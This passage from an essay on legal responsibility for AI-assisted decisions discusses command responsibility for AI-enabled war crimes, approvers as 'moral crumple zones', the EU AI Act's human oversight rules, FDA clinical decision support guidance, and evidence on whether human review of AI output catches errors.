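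Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, would still require fault but shift the burden of proof to commanders. Courts would presume that commanders were reckless if they authorized high-risk AI decision support, or failed to prevent its use, unless they could show that they had taken proper care. Commanders can find out how a system was tested more easily than prosecutors can, and the presumption would give them a reason to ask before using it. The proposal would be hard to adopt at the ICC because the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and gives defendants the right not to have the burden of proof reversed.

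Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to adapt existing law. Commanders can already be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them. Scharf and Bazzy would treat AI systems as "digital subordinates", so commanders would have to make sure the systems were properly designed and tested, monitor them, and step in when necessary. They would extend this responsibility to developers, procurement officers and operators. They reject liability without fault, partly because it would require a new treaty, and negotiating one could lead states to weaken the existing law of war.

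Command responsibility depends on a subordinate having committed a crime. Coco and Heller both point out that if an operator made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. Under the usual interpretation, the software can't be the subordinate who committed the crime, because it can't have a guilty state of mind. Coco describes a minority view that a forbidden act alone should be enough, but found no support for it in court decisions.

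Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating people who knowingly contribute to a dangerous system as accessories. Their model is the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who supplied weapons for an attack on a village. But Katanga helped people who intended to commit crimes. If everyone who worked on an AI-assisted attack believed the target was military, there may be no crime to assist. Scharf and Bazzy call the AI a "digital co-perpetrator", although they accept it has no intent. Their proposal would therefore probably require a bigger change in the law than they suggest.

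Even so, their focus on commanders makes sense, because a commander who allows 20 seconds for each review largely determines what the reviewers can know.

### The approver as a moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that approvers take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, protecting the system and the organizations behind it. Bo cites her finding that pilots remained responsible for flights even as automated systems took over more control.

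Clinicians could end up in the same position. In the anticoagulant case, the software company decided what the summary would include, and the hospital decided how many orders the doctor would review that evening. But the doctor signed the order, and a lawyer can easily prove that. Finding out why the software left out the date may require access to the company's records.

It is also unclear what a reasonable clinician would notice. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, most physicians missed each error in the AI-drafted replies. A physician who missed the child's ketoacidosis might not be negligent if a court went by what most physicians do, but the mistake would be hard to excuse if the court asked what a careful physician ought to do, because the symptoms were in the parent's message. Neither standard, applied only to the physician, would address the decision to rely on a review that most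 physicians failed.

Fear of blame can also make approvers less independent. In *Believing or doubting*, an article for the research lab of France's data protection authority, Barot (2024) points out that disagreeing with an algorithm can seem risky if people regard the algorithm as responsible for the decision. A doctor can blame the software after following bad advice, but has to defend the choice alone after overriding good advice.

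Both dangers can exist at once because different cases require different proof. Nobody may be guilty of a war crime that requires knowledge, while whoever signed may still be liable for negligence. If lawmakers closed the gap in war crimes law by making operators liable for negligence, but left commanders and developers alone, they would create another moral crumple zone. A fairer test would be whether the approver had the information, time and authority to refuse, and who was responsible if they didn't.

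### Rules about what approvers must be able to know

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

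These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it won't settle the debate about war crimes.

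An approver can also know about automation bias without knowing what is wrong with a particular proposal. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions from an aid they knew was fallible, and training in AI errors didn't fully protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score from the German company SCHUFA counted as an automated decision, even though a bank employee formally approved or rejected the loan. According to Barot, the employees always followed the score, so the court didn't consider their involvement meaningful. But frequent agreement with the score is weak evidence of careless review on its own, and what the employees did when the score was wrong would be more informative.

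In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA regulates software as a device if it fails this condition.

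Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* says that, to meet the condition, software should give clinicians relevant information about the patient and point out what is known and unknown. An article in the National Law Review adds that developers should describe the quality of the data and explain the software's limits in plain language. For the anticoagulant order, this information would seem to include the age of the kidney test.

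The FDA also considers how much time clinicians have. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that software for time-critical decisions may fail the condition, but that the agency hasn't made clear which decisions are time-critical. An order for a long-term anticoagulant might not qualify as time-critical, even if the doctor has 29 other orders to review that evening.

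The 2026 guidance is more permissive in another respect. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that software could previously qualify only if it offered a list of treatment options. The FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software no longer has to pad a list with bad options, but more doctors will receive one answer and no alternative to compare it with.

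### Whether a right to review is enough

Both sets of rules focus on what approvers can do. A doctor who can open the laboratory page has the means to review the order, even if they never open it. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* finds a similar assumption in the law of war, which presumes that people remain sufficiently aware of what their systems produce. The article calls this picture of the decision-maker idealized.

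In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can then make flawed algorithms seem safe and let agencies and software companies avoid responsibility. Green proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight they plan will work. The public would then have a chance to review the decision.

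More recent experiments suggest that Green was too pessimistic in claiming that oversight rarely works. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people with the organized screen approved fewer than half as many malicious requests as people with the short description, so better information can greatly improve oversight. Both groups had the same right to refuse, so that right can't explain the difference. These results still support Green's demand for evidence.

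Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's condition sets a minimum share of errors that human reviewers must catch. A regulator could set one and have hospitals test their doctors with errors planted in practice orders, such as overdue kidney tests. If a hospital's doctors noticed only 20% of them, the hospital could not reasonably treat their signatures as a safeguard. In court, a doctor who missed an overdue test could use the result to show that most colleagues would have missed it too, and the hospital could no longer claim that it didn't know its doctors missed such errors.
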